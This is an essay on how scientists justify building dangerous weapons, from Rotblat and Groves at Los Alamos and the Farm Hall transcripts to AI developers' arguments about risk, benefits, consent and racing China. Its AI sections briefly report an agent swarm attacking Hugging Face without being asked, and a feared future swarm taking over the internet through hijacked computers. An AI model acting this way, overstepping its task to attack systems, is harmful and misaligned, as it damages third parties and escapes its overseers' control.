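Lamperti writes that the authorities did not share the Alsos findings with the scientists at Los Alamos, although the conclusion became generally understood. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris says that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. If so, Groves must have thought that fear of Germany still motivated enough of them to matter.

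The officials in charge had never thought of the bomb only as a reply to a German one. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the physicist Nina Byers (2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting of a committee that oversaw the project. Its members generally favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because they thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

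Goudsmit discovered the difference early in 1945. According to Lamperti, who draws on Goudsmit's memoir, he told the major Groves had sent with him that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, since the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major answered that, of course, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it." Goudsmit published this in 1947, when he already knew the major had been right, so he may have sharpened the exchange. But it agrees with the 1943 minutes, which he had probably never seen.

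### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because the German danger had passed. He first told the story publicly in 1985, and historians have since found that it is more complicated than he made it sound.

In Joseph Rotblat's account, Groves's dinner-table remark in March 1944 about subduing the Soviets shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr talked to him about the danger of an arms race, and the size of the American effort persuaded him that Germany could not be far ahead. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home to Britain.

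The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, a thick dossier on Rotblat. Security agents had concluded that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secret of the bomb. He had in fact been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. The chief still insisted on secrecy, which led to the story about Rotblat's wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

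Rotblat's accounts of Groves's remark differ on how central subduing the Soviets was to the bomb project. In 1985 he recalled Groves saying that this was the bomb's real purpose, but said he could not vouch for the exact wording. Four years later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose of the project. In a version that Lamperti quotes, Groves calls it the whole purpose, and Rotblat says he remembers the words to this day.

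Other evidence makes the gist believable. Norris found that Groves had visited Los Alamos twice that March. A year later Groves asked for a raid to destroy a German plant north of Berlin that was handling nuclear materials, because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it first. More than 600 bombers took part. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, Groves testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. That was a popular thing to say in 1954, but the raid took place while the Soviet Union was still an ally.

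Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the remark, so it did not make him leave. Shortly before Rotblat died in 2005, Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who has written about the bomb project, emailed him to ask about his reasons. Bernstein reported in The New York Review of Books that Rotblat said the remark had shocked him, but Chadwick's news about Germany had made him decide to leave.

The date of the news is also uncertain. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick brought it to Los Alamos in October 1944. Sherwin objected that this was before Alsos had found its evidence, but Rotblat was certain of the date. Bernstein presumes that the news came from Alsos through Groves, which would put it in late November at the earliest. But the British had stopped seeing the German programme as a threat a year before, so Chadwick could have known in October without Alsos.

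In his interview with the National Security Archive, Rotblat said he saw on arriving at Los Alamos that his fear of a German bomb was ungrounded. The Americans, with their resources intact, were still far from a bomb, so the Germans could hardly be close. He kept working because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. That was a fair reason, but it could also occur to someone who found it hard to leave.

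Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, raised a more serious doubt at a 2012 meeting that Wellerstein attended, arguing that the project had pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had let him in as an exception. Groves was also quarrelling with the British over French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada and wanted to go back to Paris, where their old chief Joliot-Curie was a known communist. Chadwick therefore had a reason to remove everyone who was not British from his mission. But Wellerstein dates the quarrel to December 1944. If Rotblat had asked to leave in October or November, the quarrel may have made it easier for him to go, but it did not prompt his request.

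At the start of his 1985 article, Rotblat warned that he had left out personal matters and that leaving them out did not make them unimportant. His wife, Tola, had last written to him in December 1939. He told Sherwin that the reason he had agreed to give, worry about her, was partly true. He learned in 1945 that she was dead. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

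Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, concludes that the circumstances were far more complicated than Rotblat's "moralistic account", but "no less noble". That seems right. Rotblat had overcome his scruples in 1939 only because of Germany, and he stayed at Los Alamos while he still thought a German bomb possible, so he would almost certainly not have left if the Germans had been close to one. Nobody can tell whether the end of that threat would have been enough to make him leave if his wife, Tola, had been safe in Liverpool.

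### Those who stayed

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. Once he had announced his decision to leave, he could not discuss it with them, so he relied on conversations from before and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared that speaking up would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

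He may have been unfair to people who had rejected his own choice, but several of them were just as hard on themselves. Byers recounts that Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. In the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, still thought the worry about fascism had been a valid reason to start, but said it would have been good to stop a little sooner, maybe after Germany surrendered.

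When Emilio Segrè, another of the physicists, heard of Hitler's death, he responded, "We have been too late", according to Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019). Someone who wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler would have had no reason to feel too late, so Segrè seems to have seen Germany as a target.

Robert Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. At Los Alamos he ran the cyclotron group, in which Rotblat worked, and later the experimental physics division. He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1982), he recalls Oppenheimer warning him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making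 a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

Oppenheimer dominated the meeting. He argued that the nations were about to organise the United Nations at San Francisco, and that they would be planning a peace for the wrong world if they didn't know about the bomb. The scientists also suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Some accounts date the meeting to 1944, but Wilson placed it between January and April 1945. His date fits the argument about San Francisco better, because the Allies chose that city at the Yalta conference in February 1945.

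If this was the reason for going on, it soon stopped applying too. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first bomb test. By then Oppenheimer had also signed the report concluding that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The people at Wilson's meeting could not have known about the report, but they could read about the Charter in the newspapers. There is no record that anyone left because of it. Wilson later described the conclusion they had reached as a rationalisation.

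Wilson's memories are hard to reconcile. In an essay for the 25th anniversary of the first test, quoted by Lamperti, he wrote that when Germany was defeated it never occurred to him to reconsider his work, and that none of his friends raised the question then. Yet he also remembered an intense discussion of it. Perhaps they had argued it out in the cold building some weeks earlier and felt no need to repeat the discussion in May. He wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave, and that he regretted not leaving himself. A scientist from Wilson's own group had in fact left, but security had kept the reason secret.

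A note Groves wrote at the time is more revealing than any of these memoirs. On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. As Byers quotes the note, Groves replied that flinching would wreck the project and damage "the reputations of everyone" who had approved it or let it go ahead. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but would not remove the need to go ahead. The note shows that Groves was thinking about reputation, and he wrote it when he had no need to impress posterity. It does not show that reputation was decisive, since he had other reasons to continue, such as the war with Japan.

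### Whether the permission ended with the threat

If the physicists were allowed to make the bomb because of the danger from Germany, they were no longer allowed to once that danger ended. Similarly, a householder may hit a burglar who attacks her with a knife, but she may not chase him down the street and hit him after he has dropped it.

Groves answered that he could not be sure, and he was right that failing to find a bomb project does not prove there is none. But the scientists had started in 1940 on the mere possibility of a German bomb, and if that possibility is also enough to justify continuing, the work stays justified until the enemy's country is occupied. By the end of 1944 spies and then scientists had looked for a German project, which nobody had done in 1940, and had found a small research programme. Someone who starts building on weak evidence because nothing better is available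 should take better evidence seriously when it arrives.

The builder can also offer a new reason. Several physicists came to think that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and Japanese cruelty to prisoners had made many of them readier to use it. This justification has to be judged separately. It lacked the urgency of the first, because everyone on the project knew that Japan could not make atomic bombs. It also could not rest on the premise that had eased Rotblat's conscience, that the bomb was only for deterring another one.

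A physicist who stayed on the Manhattan Project after Germany surrendered in May 1945 could still have been sincere about his original fear. He may well have joined in 1942 because he feared Germany, then stayed because of curiosity, loyalty to colleagues and the war in the Pacific. But the threat from Hitler doesn't explain why he was still working on the bomb in July 1945.

### Farm Hall

The German physicists instead had to explain why they had not made a bomb. From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten of them, including Hahn and Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Early on, Kurt Diebner wondered aloud whether the house had microphones. Heisenberg laughed and said that the British did not know the real Gestapo methods, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The British government kept the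 transcripts secret until 1992.

On the evening of 6 August, a British officer told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. That night he explained to Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of U-235. Hahn asked why he had once said that fifty kilograms would be enough. About a week later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better calculation, which suggests that he had never worked the problem out carefully during the war.

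Within hours of the news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose work Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt in 1939, said he believed they had not made the bomb because all the physicists had not wanted to, on principle. If they had all wanted Germany to win, he said, they would have succeeded. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Another prisoner, Erich Bagge, later told Diebner that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say this, since it might be true of him but not of them all.

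Heisenberg's explanation was more mixed. He said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government to put 120,000 men on the job. By "moral courage" he meant the nerve to stake so much on an uncertain result, not a scruple about killing. Walther Gerlach, who had directed the uranium research in the last part of the war, went to his room and wept, and the British officer in charge thought he was behaving like a defeated general. Gerlach's reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scientists had all wanted to fail.

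Heisenberg also told a story about a German official who asked him during the war whether the Americans might drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. Wellerstein (2013), in *Heisenberg's Dresden story*, notes that the story changed slightly each time Heisenberg told it. In the earliest telling he had replied, wrongly, with "complete conviction" that they could not. In another, also on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he had thought it extremely unlikely but not impossible, which was nearly right.

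Two days after the bombing, the prisoners drew up a press statement saying that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. They did not claim to have refused on principle. The moral explanation spread later, especially through Robert Jungk's book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956. In 1959 Max von Laue, who had been at Farm Hall but had not worked on uranium, wrote to a friend that the prisoners had developed the agreed version in conversation over meals, led by Weizsäcker, and that he had heard no one mention an ethical point of view. The transcripts show that he misremembered this last point, since Weizsäcker had appealed to principle on the first evening.

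The transcripts do not rule out that scruples played a part. Scientists who disliked Hitler may have been less eager to build a bomb, and some may not have pushed hard. But they could have refused to build the bomb only if they believed they could build it, and Heisenberg's estimate that it needed a ton of U-235 suggests that he did not. Weizsäcker was probably not lying to his friends. On the evening he learned that his enemies had succeeded where he had failed, he may have found a reason that made the failure bearable, and then come to believe it.

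### Why people give the reasons they do

Sociologists have studied explanations like Weizsäcker's since C. Wright Mills published *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* in 1940. Mills treated motives as words that people use when somebody questions their conduct or they expect to be questioned. Each group and period has a stock of acceptable answers. A businessman may say that he acted for profit, but a monk would have to say that he acted for God. In 1945 a German physicist in British custody could gain a good deal from saying that he had not wanted Hitler to win, and almost nothing from saying that he had miscalculated.

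Mills thought such words were more than a cover. People ask in advance how they will explain an act, and may give it up if they can find no acceptable answer. He also thought that someone may begin an act for one motive and adopt another along the way, which can strengthen the act and win allies for it. That describes Wilson's meeting rather well. Mills was sceptical of looking for "real" motives behind the words, since further questioning only produces more words. But conduct is also evidence, and Rotblat's resignation is evidence about his motives of a kind that another interview with Oppenheimer could not provide about Oppenheimer's.

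*Accounts* (1968), by Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman, defines an account as a statement somebody makes to explain unexpected or improper behaviour. It divides accounts into excuses and justifications, as J. L. Austin had done. Excuses appeal to accident, to missing information or a lack of free choice, to biological drives, or to somebody else's fault. Justifications include claims that nobody was hurt, that the victim deserved it, or that loyalty to friends or country required it. An account works only if the audience accepts it, and audiences differ, so the same person may offer different accounts to different people.

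Oppenheimer spoke about the bomb differently to different audiences. In November 1945 he told his colleagues that it had been an organic necessity. A few years later, in an article for the public quoted in Time's *Expiation*, he wrote that the war had left scientists with "a legacy of concern" and a troubled sense of responsibility. His best-remembered account came at his 1954 security hearing, where he said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He said you argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success, and that it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

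In 1949 Oppenheimer signed an opinion that nobody should ever make a hydrogen bomb. At his 1954 security hearing, he described the 1949 design as "a tortured thing" that did not make much technical sense. By 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer said that year's programme was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. Read literally, his testimony means either that an appealing design overcame his moral objection or that the moral objection was never his real reason for opposing the bomb.

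Oppenheimer's testimony is good evidence that technical pleasure moved people at Los Alamos, but poor evidence that nothing else did. It sounds like a confession because it does him little credit. But the men judging him suspected that his moral objections had been a cover for disloyalty, so it was much safer to appear as a scientist who followed the physics wherever it led than as one who had tried to stop a weapon on principle. He also said that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, though he had attended a meeting at which twenty people asked why they were still making it. Curiosity certainly mattered. The American Scholar's *View from the Mesa* recounts that Enrico Fermi, arriving from Chicago, was struck by the staff's enthusiasm and told Oppenheimer, "Your men really do want to make a bomb." Rotblat independently put curiosity at the top of his list of motives.

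The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who have moral standards manage to act against them without feeling guilty. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. All eight have parallels in the history of weapons:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral justification: the harm serves a worthy purpose | Haber said that gas would save countless lives by ending the war sooner |
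| Euphemism | The scientists at Los Alamos called the bomb "the gadget" |
| Advantageous comparison | Haber said that gas was no crueller than flying metal |
| Displacing responsibility onto an authority | Most of Rotblat's colleagues left the bomb's use to others |
| Diffusing responsibility among many people | A weapons scientist says that he was one of thousands |
| Ignoring or distorting the consequences | A censor changed "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times |
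| Dehumanising the victims | Truman wrote, days after Nagasaki, that one has to treat a beast as a beast |
| Blaming the victims | Rabi minded the bombing of Germans less because they were Nazis |

Bandura's list helps us notice what an explanation does for the person who gives it, but not whether the explanation is true. Moral justification is on the list, but some harm does serve a worthy purpose, and Rotblat's argument for beginning work was serious even though it also eased his conscience. Counting every justification as disengagement would leave no way to justify anything. The list is more useful when several mechanisms appear together, or when someone changes their reasons but keeps the same conclusion.

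In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, lived among and studied the physicists who designed nuclear warheads at the Livermore laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described churchgoers and atheists, conservatives and liberals. Most of them had thought about the ethics of their work and could explain their view, which was that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them.

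Many of the scientists at Livermore had come for the equipment, the interesting problems and the freedom from university life, and they learned the argument for deterrence from colleagues as part of becoming weapons scientists. Their stated motive was sincere, but it had not brought them to Livermore. It may have kept them there, since some would probably have left if they had stopped believing the argument. This probably describes most weapons work better than either hypocrisy or Rotblat's summer of arguing with himself. Stated motives are therefore a poor guide to why people join, and a somewhat better guide to which beliefs they could not bear to give up.

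### Four tests

Judging a stated motive requires evidence that would be different if the motive were false. Four kinds of evidence have been useful in these cases, but each can mislead.

Records from the time are usually better than memoirs, because the writer does not yet know how things will turn out. Groves's note of March 1945 is better evidence of his motives than anything he could have said ten years later. But people also write for effect at the time. Compton's warnings of 1942 seem to have been sincere, but they also helped him get the faster bomb programme he wanted. Records can also be plainly false. Anyone who relied only on the Los Alamos security files would conclude that Rotblat left because of his wife, or that he was a Soviet spy. His 1985 article has gaps but is closer to the truth.

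Another test is whether people stop when their reason fails, as Rotblat did. The test is unfair to people who did not know their reason had failed, and Groves had tried to keep the scientists from knowing. It also reveals little about people who came to honestly believe in a new reason, or who could not easily leave. And it cannot be applied to builders whose reason never fails, such as a Soviet physicist who feared American bombs throughout the Cold War. One safeguard, described in the online essay *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, is to write down at the start of a project the situations in which one would leave it. That makes it harder to change the reason later without noticing, although a person can still persuade herself that a situation on her list has not quite arrived.

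A sacrifice is also evidence of motive if someone with a rival motive would not have made it. Rotblat risked arrest and gave up the chance to see whether the bomb worked, which someone moved by curiosity would not have done. The physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner refused any involvement with the bomb from the start, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*, and so gave up a part in the largest scientific project of their time. But Rotblat also had reasons to want to be back in Europe, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for an American. Physicists who stayed had often left good posts and comfortable homes to live behind a fence in the desert, and that sacrifice fits ambition as well as patriotism. Sacrifice also shows only how strongly a person holds a reason, not whether the reason is good.

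Finally, one can compare what people say in private with what they say in public. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker gave his friends a reason that the group left out of its statement to the press, and Hahn told him he did not believe it. Groves let his scientists keep thinking about Germany while he was worrying about Russia. Such differences need explaining, but the explanation may be innocent. Rotblat's public reason differed from his private one because an intelligence officer had ordered him to hide it. When private and public accounts match, that is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because private talk also has an audience, and someone who has deceived himself will tell his friends and the newspapers the same thing.

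## The reasons AI developers give, and whether they hold

Fritz Haber may have sincerely believed that gas would save lives by shortening the war, but the argument was bad either way. AI developers' arguments can also be good or bad regardless of the developers' motives. Several are the same ones the physicists gave. Nobody needs such arguments to build a harmless product, so the first question is how dangerous the developers think their product is.

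### How dangerous the builders think it is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Nautilus also quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who put the chance of everyone dying from superintelligence at about 50 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that there was a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a phrase that could include outcomes short of extinction.

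These figures are judgements, unsupported by any calculation like the one about nitrogen in the air. Irving does not expect his own estimate to fall below 10 per cent or rise above 90 before people either survive or don't. But the figures need not be accurate to matter. Arthur Compton's reported limit for the bomb was about three in a million. Hubinger's lowest figure is some 30,000 times that, and if the true risk were a thousand times lower than his figure, it would still be about 30 times Compton's limit.

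In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) writes that the company's latest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He compares this to staring in the dark at a pile of clothes on a chair that has begun to move. He still calls himself a true technology optimist, meaning that he expects AI to go further than almost anyone thinks.

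Other experts think the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research behind modern AI, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. He argues that people who expect machines to want power are projecting human nature onto them, and that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. He does not rule it out, but ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow, well below nuclear and biological war, which he says people really understand. Whether people understand a danger is a poor test of how seriously to take it, because nobody understood nuclear war in 1930.

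The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), objects to the way people discuss the danger more than to any particular number. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists are too quick to assume that the people who make the technology know best. He also thinks the warnings flatter the industry by implying that only a special kind of genius could have made something so dangerous. Ball is right that training a model does not make anyone an authority on the future of humanity. But the warnings could be true even if they flatter the industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the danger.

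If LeCun is right, the developers' fears are unfounded. That would not help Hubinger or Amodei justify their work now, because they have to act on what they believe, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940. Someone who has looked at the evidence carefully and agrees with LeCun can build AI with a clear conscience, but anyone who agrees with Hubinger needs a reason that outweighs a one in ten chance of killing everybody.

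### The benefits, and who agreed to the risk

The hopeful reason is that AI will do enormous good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that AI may reduce other threats to human survival, such as by helping design a vaccine against every dangerous virus, so holding it back also carries risks.

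A rough calculation shows how strong this reason is. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI will one day prevent every death, so that each year of delay means 60 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million deaths on average. A year's delay would then save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by about three quarters of a point, without counting anyone not yet born. If the delay did not lower the risk, it would only lose lives. The benefits are therefore a good reason to build AI at some point, but only a weak reason to build it quickly, unless nothing useful can be done while waiting.

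Even if the expected benefits of building AI outweigh the risks, the people exposed to those risks have not accepted them. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably choose an operation that kills one patient in ten, but her surgeon may not perform it without her consent just because he thinks the odds are good. NDTV, in a syndicated article on why companies keep building AI, acknowledges that the benefits may outweigh the risks but says the decision "arguably deserves a more democratic process."

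There is some evidence of what people would choose. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. But people who want AI developed more slowly may still want it developed, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

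A developer can reply that the public knows about AI and its risks. Edward Teller wanted responsibility for the bomb to pass to the people, who did not know it existed. AI companies have published their warnings, and elected governments could stop the companies. This is an advantage over Los Alamos. It gives the companies something like permission from American voters, though nobody asked those voters directly, and voters in other countries had no say.

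Some developers concede most of the objection. Amodei says that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, went further in an essay about his move. He put the chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Someone who believes that has to explain why it's better for the company to do this work than to leave it alone, and can't justify joining by pointing to the cures it may discover. The usual answer is that other people will do the work anyway, or do it worse.

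### Learning safety by building

Developers also say that they cannot make AI safe without building it. Anthropic said in 2023 that its most serious worries might arise only with systems near human level, and that progress on them would be difficult or impossible without access to such systems. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, learns from the problems and tries to fix them in the next one. NDTV compares this to spaceflight, since engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but cannot really test it without going to space.

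The flu researchers defended their ferret experiments in much the same way, but H5N1 was already circulating in birds. Superintelligence, like mirror bacteria, does not exist and will not if nobody makes it. Unless others would build it anyway, building it as preparation means creating a danger in order to study it.

Amodei offers a better version, which depends on timing. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

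But if the gold mine is almost endless, companies can keep learning from the models they have without training stronger ones. His bacteria analogy also raises a problem for his argument. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence by studying the models of 2026, and the first thorough test would come with the superintelligence itself.

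Amodei could answer that progress comes in steps, each close enough to the last for most lessons to carry over. But the bomb tested at Bikini in 1954 was also one in a series, and its designers still badly underestimated its power. Learning from mistakes also works only as long as people survive them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, and researchers learned a lot from the attack. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

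What developers learn also depends on whether they understand the faults they find. William Saunders, who spent three years on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*, about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can). In it he ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof is at the top, though he thinks it impossible for AI, and "vibes" are at the bottom. Near the bottom he puts the case where developers patch a dangerous behaviour without knowing why it happened, which leaves them with no idea how many similar faults remain. By his standard, developers learn about safety from building a system only if they take the time to find out what went wrong.

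### A careful company at the front

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was founded on the careful-builder argument. It has called its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. Most of its founders came from OpenAI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest defence. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see what they are doing, and whether it will hold back a model when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He says Anthropic can also reduce the risk from other companies by starting a "Race to the Top", because they can copy the safety methods it publishes and have to compete with it for staff. When recruits accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies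 they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

This improves on the plain careful-builder argument because it doesn't require the careful company to win. In the earlier invented example, joining the race lowered the risk from 20 to 19 per cent. If the rival also copied enough good practice to cut its own risk from 20 to 18 per cent, joining would lower the total to 17.4 per cent. There is some evidence that companies copy one another. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, OpenAI produced a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Governments were pressing all three at the time, so Anthropic's example can't be the whole explanation.

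But rivals copy speed as well as caution. Amodei admits that a company at the front influences others more but "also accelerates the field". The industry's history supports his second point, because the argument that a careful builder should lead has repeatedly prompted people to start competing companies. OpenAI's founders meant it as a safer alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders meant theirs as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and came to distrust it, started xAI in 2023.

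Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. The record alone can't do that, because validating the strategy requires comparing this world with one in which Anthropic never existed. In that world, AI might have advanced more slowly, or Google and OpenAI might have been equally fast and less careful. Honest people inside the company can disagree about which is true, but they also have a strong interest in believing the second.

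In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and points out that Amodei's own company is winning. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned." Amodei compares the independent evaluators he has invited into Anthropic to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because governments can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to voluntary promises, but it is weaker against Amodei's position as a whole, because he also calls for legislation in his November essay.

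Being more careful than a rival may not be enough either. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Taking more care than competitors reduces familiar risks, but when nobody knows how to avoid a danger, slowing down matters more. Pachocki and Amodei seem to agree about that.

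Carlsmith treated his own decision as partly separate from the question of whether Anthropic should exist. A person can do good inside an organisation that does harm on balance, and he took a job helping to shape the character of its model, Claude. This argument is stronger than the older chemist's advice to George, because Carlsmith meant to change how the company did its work, not just slow it down. But Jonathan Glover's point about side effects applies to him. When a philosopher who thinks the danger is real goes to work for one of the companies, others may more readily believe the work is acceptable.

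### China will not pause

The argument that the enemy may build it first is now about China instead of Germany. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Amodei shares his fear, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, so that the United States and its allies can slow down without losing their lead.

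China is closer to the United States in AI than Germany was in the race to build an atomic bomb. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded from a similar estimate that "every month counts."

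That does not follow if China keeps up partly by learning from American companies. Chinese companies can learn from American models after their release, for example by distillation (training one model on another's answers), and can use methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Suppose the help gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies then keep each new model to themselves for six months longer, their rivals lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since each further step in ability takes several times more computing. These are estimates about a slowdown nobody has tried, and Chinese companies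 might find other ways to catch up, but the estimates make Bessent's premise look much less certain than he suggested.

China might not refuse to slow down if the United States did too. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments announced further talks and a hotline for AI incidents. That is far short of an agreement to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, but did not limit their missiles by treaty until 1972. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump had answered Amodei's call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins," and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's chip restrictions are supposed to make it safe to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Still,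 Niels Bohr's 1944 proposal failed partly because nobody took it to the Soviet Union, whereas the United States and China have at least begun to talk.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace questions whether racing is in anyone's interest. People may race, she notes, without being in a contest that rewards racing. Chess champions who played furiously at an event that gave prizes only for checkers would have a bad strategy. She compares AI companies and countries to cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She argues that seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to copy them.

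A small game makes her point more precise. Two countries each choose whether to race or go slowly, and invented numbers show how good each result is for us. In the ordinary race, AI always stays under control. In the other version, there is no danger if both go slowly, but if either races, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

| | The other country goes slowly | The other country races |
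|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race: we go slowly | 60 | 20 |
| Ordinary race: we race | 90 | 40 |
| Possible disaster: we go slowly | 60 | 10 |
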